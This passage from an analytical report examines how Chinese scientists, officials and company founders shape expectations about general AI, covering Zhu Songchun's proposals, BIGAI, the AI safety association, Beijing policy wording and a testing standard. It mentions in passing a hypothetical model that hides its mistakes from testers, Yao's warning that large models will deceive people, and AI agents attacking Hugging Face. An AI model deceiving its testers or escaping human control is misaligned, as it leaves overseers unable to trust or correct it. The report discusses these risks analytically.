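This is plausible, since investors act on what they expect others to achieve, but it doesn't show that the barriers are imaginary. More confidence would not get Chinese companies the chips that American export controls block. DeepSeek's success later that month gave Zhu a good example of a Chinese company doing well despite the barriers, though it didn't use his method.

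Yuan also reports that Zhu instead wanted China to explain general AI better to the public, adopt his "small data, big task" approach, and build research teams that can escape destructive competition. He wanted new ways of evaluating and rewarding researchers, and he recommended large simulations of society in which officials could experiment with methods of government. He summed up the strategy with a military maxim of Mao's, 你打你的、我打我的, roughly "you fight your way and I'll fight mine".

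Zhu's own institutes specialise in two of these, small-data methods and social simulators. His advice could still be right, but an official would have good reason to get a second opinion. He also counted China's large population as an advantage because it supplies massive amounts of training data, an odd emphasis for an advocate of small data.

In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported his complaint that government agencies have a poor understanding of AI. By then he had been on the CPPCC for two years, so he presumably didn't think his advice had changed many minds. In July 2026 he described the AGI race as a story told by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington.

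In 2023 Zhu used the race to argue for a national programme, but he now calls the race a story. He reconciles these seemingly conflicting positions by arguing that China should compete by a different route. In January 2025 he said that general AI was not *merely* a technological competition, so he accepts that there is one. He rejects the belief that the country with the most data, chips and computing power must win it. He added that no single path leads to general AI. A national programme could pursue several paths, as America's wartime bomb project did when it developed uranium and plutonium weapons side by side because nobody knew which would work.

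Zhu's answer is consistent, but it weakens his case for hurrying. If developers of large models are on the wrong path, China needn't rush to overtake them. To justify urgency, he would have to show that a rival was making progress on the right path. The press report of his 2023 proposal mentions more than $2 billion of American investment in university laboratories working on AGI, but doesn't specify which methods they used. He could instead argue that general AI would be worth having whatever other countries do. That would be a better argument, though probably less persuasive to officials. His bomb comparison appeals to the fear of falling behind, much like the American story he criticises.

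### What BIGAI received

Zhu's institute has had a lot of state support, but much of it came before he could make proposals to the CPPCC. Most of these dates come from BIGAI's own brochure:

| Support | Date | Before or after the March 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Backing from Beijing and two ministries to set up BIGAI | 2020 | Before |
| Special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities | 2021 | Before |
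| National key laboratory with Peking University | 2023, or possibly late 2022 | Probably planned before |
| Doctoral programme supported by the education ministry | 2023 | Unclear |
| Mention of Tongtong in the Beijing government's annual report | January 2025 | After |
| "National Model Worker" title for Zhu | 2025 | After |

The key laboratory is the most important item with a disputed date. BIGAI dates it to 2023, but Peking University's web page *National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is dated 23 December 2022, ten weeks before Zhu's proposal. The page's date isn't conclusive, because a university can rewrite an old page without changing the date. Still, a ministry is unlikely to plan and approve a national laboratory in a few weeks, so the work probably started in 2022.

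A supervisor at BIGAI and another at the student's university share the teaching in the doctoral programme. One student started at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023. The universities had to agree on places before then, so they may well have been discussing the programme before March.

BIGAI's brochure dates the Beijing government's mention of Tongtong to 2024 in one place and 2025 in two others, perhaps because the city presents its report each January and reviews the previous year. The mention shows that city officials were happy to claim Tongtong as a local achievement, which they could do without accepting Zhu's theory of intelligence. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council gave Zhu the Model Worker title for his contributions to AI innovation and the use of AI in industry. It is a high honour, but the state also gives it to many people in other kinds of work.

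The project's funding is harder to establish. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine that drew on a profile in The Guardian, reports that the state had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in it, but gives no breakdown or dates. Even $900 million would be less than a tenth of what Microsoft planned to add to its investment in OpenAI.

All of this falls short of the national programme Zhu asked for. BIGAI calls its organisation a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), borrowing the official term for concentrating the country's resources on one goal. Professors explore ideas in universities, BIGAI combines the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with companies put them to use. This arrangement resembles the clusters Zhu proposed, but on a small scale and centred on his own institute.

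Support that came after the proposal may also have had other causes. The authorities choose the CPPCC's members, so Zhu's seat was a sign that officials already valued him. Their goodwill could have led to both the seat and the later support, even if nobody had read his proposal. ChatGPT is another possible cause, because it made anything called general AI more attractive to fund.

Better evidence of the proposal's influence may exist, because government departments have to reply to CPPCC proposals and publish some of the replies. If the science ministry wrote to Zhu that it was creating a fund in response to his request, that would be strong evidence of influence. A reply containing only thanks and a list of existing programmes would suggest that the proposal changed little.

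The state also asks BIGAI for help. The institute says in its brochure that it was a core member of the public security ministry's 2024 cyber-defence exercise and supplied a system that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Such work brings Zhu's staff into regular contact with officials, but the ministry may value the security testing without caring how general AI will arrive.

### Wu Zhaohui and "several paths"

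Some scientists take office themselves. Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist, was president of Zhejiang University before he became vice-minister of science and technology. He was vice-minister when he gave both speeches discussed in this report.

Wu gave the first in June 2023 at the annual conference of Huang's institute, BAAI. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* presents a news report in Chinese beside an English translation. In the English, Wu says that ChatGPT has accelerated the arrival of "the era of general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase is 通用人工智能发展时代, the era of general AI's *development*, which is a weaker claim because a country can spend decades developing a technology before it has the finished product.

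Wu also expected that connecting brains to computers would sharpen people's perception and thinking, and thought that combining biological and machine intelligence might produce new forms of intelligence, including superintelligence. He probably drew this expectation from his own research on such connections rather than from Zhu or Huang.

Wu gave the second speech at the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024. According to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation, he said that China should pursue several paths to general AI. He also said that large models had become the mainstream technical route, and that breakthroughs such as ChatGPT and the video model Sora had opened the way to general AI. He thought that combining different techniques was bringing general AI closer, and he expected large and small models to work together. He was therefore recommending other approaches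 alongside large models, whereas Zhu thinks the mainstream route cannot succeed.

The science ministry funds both BIGAI and BAAI, which is consistent with what Wu said. The funding doesn't show which institute's approach its officials think is right. An official who gave Zhu's approach only a one-in-five chance might still fund it, because missing the right approach could cost China far more than one institute's budget. Funding several approaches makes sense for officials who don't know which is right, and it lets them avoid choosing publicly between two eminent professors.

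Wu told the 2024 forum that AI might surpass people in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests. A group of advisers who were then trying to set up a Chinese AI safety institute shared this concern. Neither account of Wu's speeches includes a date for general AI.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Wu led China's delegation to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced AI. China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates its founding to June 2025, but the earlier date is more convincing because *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the Paris launch in detail.

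The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Some members test AI models, but the association itself doesn't seem to, unlike its British counterpart. Its leaders claim to have government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but say the exact relationship is unclear. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* adds that the association had not announced a director and listed ten experts without giving their roles.

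Its advisers therefore depend mainly on connections they already had:

- Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work in 2024.
- Xue Lan, an expert on public policy at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. He also chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021.
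- Fu Ying is a diplomat, not a scientist. She was a vice-minister of foreign affairs and now runs Tsinghua's centre for international security. The association's website doesn't list her, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes her as its main public spokesperson.

The three have complementary skills. Suppose a foreign institute finds that a new model hides its mistakes from its testers. Yao could judge whether the experiment was sound, Xue could turn the finding into a recommendation for the State Council, and Fu could explain to diplomats what other governments were likely to do. They could do this without an association, but having one gives them a recognised reason to meet foreign institutes and hear about results early.

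At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers spoke in favor of a national safety institute. A month later, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. Singer and colleagues think the association's network structure spared the government from having to pick a winner, and that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. If so, the government's support is weak evidence that leaders share the advisers' fears, and even weaker evidence that they expect general AI soon.

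### What the advisers say about arrival

These advisers say much more about the dangers of general AI than about when it will come. An urgent warning doesn't necessarily mean that an adviser expects it soon. If safety research might take twenty years, it makes sense to start now even if general AI is thirty years away. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of it arriving within ten years can also want a great deal of preparation, because the possible harm is so large.

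Yao comes closest to a view on how general AI will arrive. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024 he said people had "suddenly found a way to create a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. That puts him nearer to Huang, who thinks the path is open, than to Zhu. According to MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, Yao warned a year later that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. He evidently thinks large models can become that intelligent, but the remark gives no date.

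Yao and Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science*, "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", which warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI. The article urges readers to take seriously the possibility that general systems will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, which means before 2040. This is the closest either man comes to giving a date here, but it doesn't show that either expects this to happen by then. More than twenty other scientists also signed the article, so its wording may be vaguer than what Yao or Xue would say alone.

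Zeng Yi, the brain researcher, also belongs to the association. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that people had not yet given superintelligence a practical reason to protect them, "which may take decades to achieve". This most naturally means that finding such a reason may take decades, not that superintelligence is decades away. In April 2026 he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Xue told the same panel that international agreements on AI were too fragmented to be very effective.

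Fu's subject is diplomacy. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she discussed the association's launch and argued that cooperation on AI safety must rise above geopolitics. Her argument does not depend on when general AI arrives. An official who wanted a technical judgement about its arrival would need to ask Yao or another scientist.

The leadership's public language on risk is close to the scientists'. On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control and ensure that AI is "always under human control", as quoted by MIRI. Xue's committee had used almost the same words in its 2021 norms, and so had Wu in March 2024, while he was vice-minister, so officials were using such language before the association existed. Xue may have helped to spread it through his earlier work, but its appearance in Xi's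 speech doesn't show that the association influenced Xi.

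## Which scientists' ideas appear in policy documents

In May 2023, two months after Zhu Songchun asked for a national programme, Beijing's city government published 21 measures to promote general AI. Item 11 closely matches a description of Zhu's institute, but the four items before it cover large models, the approach he rejects.

The table matches short phrases from these measures and five later texts with the scientists whose positions they most resemble. Hannas and colleagues quote the Beijing measures and summarise a plan by Haidian, the Beijing district that contains Peking and Tsinghua universities. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation describes a Shanghai notice and quotes the State Council's opinions on AI Plus. The other two texts are Beijing city plans. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* is about robots, and *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*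 covers the digital economy from 2026 to 2030.

| Text | Phrase | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing measures, May 2023, heading above items 7 to 11 | 大模型等通用人工智能技术, "large models and other general AI technologies" | Huang Tiejun |
| Beijing measures, item 11 | 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to general AI" | Zhu; on the brain, Xu Bo and Pu Muming |
| Haidian plan, April 2024 | "interact with the environment in real time" | Zhu, Xu, Pu, and Huang's earlier view |
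| Beijing robot plan, 2025–2027 | 实现通用人工智能的重要技术路径, "an important technical path to achieving general AI" | The same four |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence | Several, including Zhou Bowen on science |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | 加速科学大模型建设应用, "speed up the building and use of large models for science" | Zhou |
| Beijing digital economy plan, 2026–2030 | 单位电力生成词元数量, "tokens generated per unit of electricity" | Huang; on efficiency, Zhang Yaqin |

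### Item 11

The Beijing Municipal Government's (2023) English summary of the measures lists three new paths under item 11: general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The fuller translation by Hannas and colleagues adds a unified theoretical framework, standards for rating and testing, and programming languages. BIGAI's motto is "Pursuing a Unified Theory of Artificial Intelligence to Create General Intelligent Agents", and it has its own test and programming language. The list fits BIGAI much better than any of the other five institutes.

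However, neither translation of item 11 mentions values, Zhu's most distinctive idea. Hannas and colleagues suggest that his approach suits China's rulers because an agent with built-in values would be easier to control than a large model. If that was what attracted Beijing's officials, it is odd that they left values out.

The city also wanted researchers to study how neurons connect and encode information, and to use the results to design new networks and training methods. This is Xu and Pu's programme, and it does not go nearly as far as Zeng Yi's claim that general AI requires a copy of the brain's structure.

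Items 7 to 10 cover algorithms, training data, evaluation, and software and hardware for large models. Huang would welcome all four, but the officials didn't need him to suggest them. According to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023), the city had already promised in February to help local technology companies match ChatGPT.

Readers have interpreted the measures differently. Hannas and colleagues present item 11 as recognition that China needs alternatives to large models. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Fynn Heide of GovAI saw a clear shift towards the methods of DeepMind and OpenAI, and he gave research on alternative methods only half a sentence. His reading fits the number of items, since only one of the 21 is about new paths. But an item can be worth a few thousand yuan or a few billion, so the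 count doesn't show how the city divided its money.

### Robots, science and tokens

Haidian's three-year plan for embodied AI includes humanoid robots that replicate some functions of the brain. This idea could come from Zhu, from Xu and Pu, or from the three paths that Huang was still describing at about that time. It could also come from none of them, since Haidian has 1,300 AI companies and some of them presumably want to sell robots.

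Beijing's robot plan has a goal similar to Zhu's but a method closer to Huang's. It treats embodied intelligence as a path to general AI, but calls for a dataset on the scale of ten million entries, which is not small data. An official note on the draft, 北京市科委's *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*, explains that the robot's "brain" is to be a large model and its "cerebellum" a library of skills. The note also says intelligence will "emerge" (涌现) after more research, a word often used by people who believe in scaling.

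The same note gives the officials' industrial reasons for the plan. China might lead in robotics because it has strong supply chains and many places to use robots. The obstacles are unsettled algorithms, expensive hardware and few ways to make money. An official could accept all of this without a view on whether larger models will become general.

Shanghai named "scientific intelligence" and embodied intelligence as research priorities in October 2023, in 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于印发《上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）》的通知* (2023), before Zhou Bowen began running the city's AI laboratory. Zhou promotes AI for science and may have supported the idea from elsewhere, but he could also have adopted a priority that the city already had.

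The 2023 Shanghai text also said the city wanted to create an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI. Shanghai's officials were probably repeating the Politburo, which had said in April that China should attach importance to general AI and create an innovation ecosystem. Heide identifies this as the first time a readout of a Politburo meeting promoted general AI.

The AI Plus opinions give a prominent place to agents (智能体), a word that has become common. Later opinions on putting AI Plus into practice, translated by Sinocism, define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and call them "an important form of artificial intelligence products and services". A program that books train tickets could meet this definition without setting its own goals or having values, so the officials were not describing the kind of general agent Zhu has spent years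 trying to build.

In its digital economy plan, the city of Beijing expects its data centres to generate 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour in 2030, up from 5 million in 2025. This is a local target, so it isn't evidence of what the national five-year plan adopted in 2026 contains. But city officials evidently expect people to still want huge numbers of tokens in 2030, which fits Huang's ideas better than Zhu's. The fourfold gain is also far less than the hundredfold efficiency gain Zhang Yaqin wanted, although he didn't expect it from one city in five years.

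### When "general AI" means a large model

All these comparisons depend on what officials mean by general AI, and often they just mean large models. The phrase 通用大模型 is particularly easy to misread in translation. It means a general-purpose large model, as opposed to a 行业大模型, a large model for one industry. A general-purpose model might answer questions about cooking, law and football, while an industry model might only look for cracks in steel. Calling a model 通用 doesn't mean it can do most of what a person can do.

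The Beijing measures use the term "general AI" loosely. Six of the 21 items are about applying general AI, which the city's own English summary calls "AGI", to areas such as medicine, driving and finance. In finance, the planned uses include customer support. Officials who expected a machine with the mental range of a person would probably have planned more ambitious uses.

The city set even clearer targets in July 2024, when it issued its own AI Plus plan, partly to carry out the 2023 measures on general AI. According to 王 (2026) in the newspaper 中国城市报, the city aimed to have three to five large foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful cases of their use by the end of 2025. Similarly, 中国电子信息产业发展研究院 (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, used sales of large language models to show the growth of what it called the general AI industry.

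One way to check what "general AI" means in a sentence is to replace it with "large models" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. "Apply large models in finance" makes sense, but "Embodied intelligence is an important path to achieving large models" doesn't, because companies had built large models years before Beijing wrote its robot plan. In that plan, general AI has to be something that doesn't exist yet. The same is true in item 11, which is about a new path to general AI.

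### Three readings

The ambiguity of 通用 ("general") seriously weakens Johnson's case that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. One of his main pieces of evidence is a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told officials to plan 通用大模型 and industry-specific large models together. He correctly translates 通用大模型 as "general large models", but then concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". The ministry's instruction supports only the conclusion that China wanted two kinds of large model for its factories.

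In some of his other examples, too, "general AI" covers more than AGI. More than 120 companies entered a competition for applications of general AI that Inner Mongolia held in December 2023, and at least some entrants must have used less general systems. A centre that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024 has general AI in its name, but its work includes studying how large models function and writing software for scientific computing.

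Johnson describes the AI Plus opinions as having "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. This description relies on his interpretation, because none of the phrases he quotes from the opinions contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, but it is in a phrase he quotes from the 2017 national AI plan, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

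Johnson's best evidence comes from two cities. Beijing wanted new paths to general AI, and Shanghai organised a research competition around several of them. He could have strengthened his case with Beijing's robot plan, or with the Politburo's April 2023 statement, which he doesn't mention. Heide reports that the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, explained the Politburo's term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That sounds like more than a chatbot, but the explanation is the newspaper's, not the Politburo's. This evidence could show that some Chinese officials want AGI in the strong sense, but not that AGI is central to national strategy.

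Hannas and colleagues argue instead that China is diversifying by funding large models and several alternatives at once. Their strongest evidence is the Beijing measures, which provide for both in one document. They also cite Wu Zhaohui's call for several paths. Shanghai's 2023 measures, which they don't cite, also support their argument. The title of those measures is about large models, but the city also offered to fund basic theory for general AI and new model architectures.

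The claim that government officials realise large models have "fundamental limitations" goes too far. That judgement appears in none of the policy wording quoted as evidence, and officials may fund other paths to general AI because they don't know which will work.

A third group of analysts thinks Chinese policy puts applications first and isn't much concerned with AGI. AEI (2025) contrasts American interest in AGI with Chinese officials' interest in spreading AI through the economy in the near term. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China prioritizes long-term development goals. In the DigiChina forum on the 2025 Politburo session, the researcher Kristy Loke pointed out that after ChatGPT the government worked on nationwide access to computing power and data, rather than picking a few AGI champions and giving them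 the key resources.

The numbers in the plans are the best evidence for this view. Beijing's robot plan sets 2027 targets of at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale uses and 10,000 robots. A draft of *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施*, from the city's eastern sub-centre, offers companies vouchers worth up to 500,000 yuan a year towards renting computing power. To qualify for the most generous rate, a company has to show good results from using AI, but not progress towards general AI.

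But applications are also much easier to count than progress towards general AI. A city can plan for 1,000 successful uses of large models, whereas it can't sensibly set a percentage target for building general AI. Officials who cared equally about both goals would still fill their plans with figures about applications, so those figures make the difference in priority look larger than it is.

The absence of AGI from Xi's published remarks to the Politburo in 2025 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Helen Toner of CSET noted in the same forum that the account didn't mention large language models either. Chinese officials were putting a great deal of effort into those models at the time, so an omission from the account doesn't show that the leadership lacked interest.

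Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought officials tacitly supported whatever ends up being called AGI, provided it was useful to the economy and reasonably safe. Her view falls between the claim that China is racing to AGI and the claim that it doesn't care, and it fits the documents better than either. Beijing's officials want to sell robots and to reach general AI, and they hope robots will help with both. The portfolio reading is also right about Beijing, but the parts of the portfolio are not equal. Applications are much more prominent in the national texts than any theory of how general AI will arrive.

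### How much shared wording can prove

If a policy document and a scientist use the same words, their positions are compatible. That isn't enough to show that the scientist influenced the document. It depends on how likely officials were to use those words anyway:

strength of the evidence = P(words | influence) / P(words | no influence)

One unusual phrase in a policy document can be stronger evidence of a scientist's influence than a dozen fashionable ones. By 2024 almost any Chinese plan for robots would have mentioned embodied intelligence. Suppose the chance was 95% if Zhu had influenced the plan and 90% if he hadn't. Finding the phrase would then multiply the odds that he influenced it by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. "General intelligent agents" was a rarer phrase in early 2023. If the chances were 50% and 5%, finding it would multiply the odds by ten. These figures are invented for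 illustration.

Timing can also help, mostly by ruling people out, but it doesn't rule out Zhu. Johnson cites a Peking University page from March 2023 that describes BIGAI's job as building "general intelligent agents", so the phrase was in use at least two months before the city published item 11. Beijing had also sponsored BIGAI since 2020, so its officials had ample opportunity to learn the institute's vocabulary.

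The officials may have simply listed work that they were already paying for. If so, Zhu's ideas would still have reached the document, but the document wouldn't have changed what the city did. An official's account of who suggested item 11 would settle the matter, but none seems to be public.

### A standard that Zhu helped to write

There is direct evidence of who wrote one later document, *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (2026), a standard for testing how well a general AI understands what it sees in a home. Beijing's market regulator issued it on 27 May 2026, and it came into force on 1 September. The city's science commission proposed the standard, BIGAI is listed first among the ten organisations that drafted it, and Zhu is one of the 22 named drafters. Five of the drafters, including Zhu, also co-wrote the Tong Test paper, as the Chinese version of its author list confirms.

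The document, which carries the city government's name, defines general AI as AI that learns and generalises efficiently, and that can generate and complete tasks nobody defined in advance, based on its complex and changing surroundings. These are the first two of Zhu's three criteria. The definition omits the third, values, as item 11 did.

The standard has two main scores. The first measures how well a system copes with different kinds of task:

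T = μ − λσ

Here μ is the system's average accuracy across the kinds of task, σ is the standard deviation of those accuracies, and λ sets the penalty for uneven performance. With λ = 1, a system that scores 30% on every kind of task gets 0.30. One that scores 60% on half of them and 0% on the rest has the same average but gets 0. The formula therefore rewards breadth, as Zhu would want.

An appendix gives an example in which two unnamed large models score 0.172 and 0.108 on eight household activities like those in BIGAI's published studies. The drafters also list marks for human children but don't calculate their score, which would be about 0.55. The example again omits Tongtong.

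The second score is for initiative. The tester gives the system no instructions, waits, and then combines two results:

S = αR + (1 − α)C

R measures how relevant the system's chosen tasks were to a household's needs, and C is the share of the expected kinds of task that it completed. The suggested value of α is 0.5. If R were 0.8 and the system completed four of the eight expected kinds of task, it would score 0.65.

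To calculate R, testers first list real household needs, then use a language model to measure how close the description of each chosen task is to the descriptions on the list. A usable test apparently needed both a finite list and a language model, although Zhu has argued that no finite list of tasks can define general intelligence and that language models have no real understanding. A robot that noticed something important but unusual, such as a smell of burning from next door, might lose marks because its task wasn't close to anything on the list.

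This is much stronger evidence of influence than the wording of item 11. The two may be connected, because the city asked for testing standards for general AI in 2023 and BIGAI helped draft one three years later. But standards bodies commonly ask interested organisations to do the drafting, and the other drafters here included Alibaba and iFlytek. They had little reason to object to Zhu's definition, since it doesn't exclude large models and the standard is voluntary. A company in Beijing can still sell a home robot as general AI without putting it through the test.

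## Company founders and economic planners as rival sources of expectations

On 20 January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited experts and business people to comment on the government's draft annual report. One of them was Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 on the same day. Four weeks later Liang was in the audience when Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing.

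Li wanted comments on economic policy from his meeting, and Xi wanted his to restore confidence in private business. Neither meeting was about general AI. The official account of Xi's meeting names six speakers, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Liang and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma attended but were not among the six.

Leaders also meet company heads on tours. Xi visited a Shanghai incubator for large-model start-ups on 29 April 2025, four days after the Politburo's lecture on AI. In July Li opened the World AI Conference in the same city and talked with the heads of companies and research institutions, whom Geopolitechs (2025) does not name. Li told the conference that in April Xi had described AI as on the verge of explosive growth. Xi could have picked up that expectation from the founders, the lecturer, or the news.

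The founder most visibly present at Xi's meetings in 2026 was an American, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. He attended Xi's summits with Donald Trump in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese founders may well have had unreported meetings with Xi.

### What the founders expect

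In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌, Liang said general AI might be two, five or ten years away, but would arrive in our lifetimes. The earliest of those dates has now passed. DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, models that handle several kinds of data, and language itself. He thought mathematics and code were a natural testing ground because a program can check the answers, as in Go. His view is closer to Huang Tiejun's than to Zhu Songchun's, though he was less certain than Huang that the path to general AI had been found.

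Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive and one of its co-founders, is more confident. In September 2025 he called AGI "a certainty" and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation. The remark includes no date for AGI's arrival. Wu may believe what he said, but it is also useful to Alibaba, which sells computing power and had promised in February to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI equipment over three years.

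Johnson cites Wu's speech, along with the launch of R1, as a sign that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. But Wu is a chief executive, and his speech is evidence of what he thinks, or wants customers to think. Johnson also describes firms as aligning their strategies with national directives. If so, Wu could have been following the state's expectations instead of forming them. His speech also can't have influenced the AI Plus opinions, which came out a month earlier.

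Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, told the January 2026 summit in Beijing that AGI needs sustained investment and won't bring quick wins. His two roles show how poorly the labels "founder" and "scientist" separate people. ChinaTalk notes that Zhipu concentrates on state customers, so Tang has both commercial and academic reasons to talk to officials.

The company researchers at the same summit talked more about what they lacked. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, thought America might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said American firms put a lot of it into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to deliver existing products. Yao Shunyu of Tencent wanted better Chinese chipmaking, business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to take risks on unproven ideas. An official listening to them would learn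 that Chinese firms are short of chips, but not when to expect general AI.

### Did DeepSeek prompt the Politburo session?

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, 95 days after DeepSeek released R1 and six and a half years after its previous session on AI. If such sessions occurred at random, on average once every six and a half years, the chance of one falling in any given three-month period would be about 4%. In the DigiChina forum on the session, the China analyst Paul Triolo called the timing important because DeepSeek had just swept through the country's AI sector.

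AI mattered far more in 2025 than in 2019, so a session on it was becoming likely even without DeepSeek. Triolo himself gives other reasons for the leaders' interest, including American technology controls and a growing belief in China that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage.

One earlier lecturer needed more than three months to prepare. If Zheng Nanning needed as long, the Party must have chosen the subject within days of R1's release or before it. Li's invitation to Liang must also have gone out before R1 was famous, so officials were already interested in the company. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, came out in late December and may have prompted that interest. Alternatively, the Party may have put AI on its list of subjects in 2024 for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

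None of the specialists in the forum cites a document that links DeepSeek to the choice of subject. A dated list of planned sessions would largely settle the question, but the Party doesn't publish one. DeepSeek probably made the session more urgent, but it seems to have had less effect on policy. Kristy Loke, another contributor, found no strategic adjustment in Xi's remarks. She thought they confirmed his existing approach, in which the state gives strong support but companies produce the breakthroughs.

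### What the planners want

Economic officials are quite specific about what they expect from AI, and very little of it concerns general AI. At the industry ministry's meeting in June 2025, officials asked for large models to be used throughout manufacturing, stronger AI companies and high-level open-source communities. They also asked for technology to detect faked content and for new ethical rules.

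Most of this list makes sense no matter when general AI arrives, so an official could support it without siding with either Zhu or Huang. The same is true of Sun Ninghui's 2024 advice to the legislature.

Officials like to report results of the same kind. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a feature in the state-run Global Times, reported that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI and that generative AI had over 600 million users. Adoption targets are easy to meet, though, because a factory that uses a chatbot to write letters may count as much as one that has redesigned its production line.

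A view of general AI ought to matter in judging overinvestment. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to go into AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In August an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning ministry, promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. In November the commission warned that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar.

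Whether ten new data centres are too many depends on what people will use them for. Imagine that the country needs six if AI stays roughly as it is, and fifty if general AI arrives. A planner who gives general AI no chance would build six. One who gives it a 10% chance would expect to need

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 50 = 10.4

and might think ten was about right. (A cautious planner would still build fewer, since an empty data centre costs a lot.) So the founders' forecasts could affect planning through this route, if planners believed them.

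The public warnings don't show whether economic planners share the founders' expectations. Xi was complaining about duplication, and someone who expects AI to transform the whole economy can still object to thirty provinces building the same thing. The commission's similar worry about robots is compatible with Huang's hope that they will match people at everyday work within two or three years, since most of the 150 companies could fail even if he is right.

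### "Thinking machines" and "super intelligence"

Leaders' own words in 2026 sound more like a forecast, but they need to be distinguished from the words of the people reporting them. Chen and Gu's feature opens with the question "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" and then turns to Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July. Chen and Gu ask that question in their own voice. They attribute to Xi the milder statement that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI's development.

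The question wouldn't be a prediction even if Xi had asked it himself, and the scientists' warnings about risk aren't predictions either. His call in the same speech for AI to stay under human control could be about existing agents, which had attacked Hugging Face days earlier, so that isn't a prediction.

The September dispute over names is no more revealing. After Xi's visit to Washington, the Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called it an AI dialogue. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. The ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but did not adopt the term. On 28 September its spokesman still called it an "intergovernmental dialogue on AI" (人工智能政府间对话), according to Xinhua.

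The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems that already exist, so the difference in terms doesn't show that Washington expects superintelligence and Beijing doesn't. 聯合新聞網, citing Reuters, reported that after the leaders met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must take part in any military decision made by "SI". That rule would be of little use if it applied only to machines smarter than any human. China avoided endorsing an American slogan by keeping the older term, a choice compatible with any forecast.

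### Who speaks for China

China's representative in the dialogue, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, is an economic planner who ran the NDRC from 2017 to 2023 and now handles trade talks with the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that he met Bessent and the American trade representative in New York on 20 September, and that the two sides discussed AI alongside trade. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads. When the governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side.

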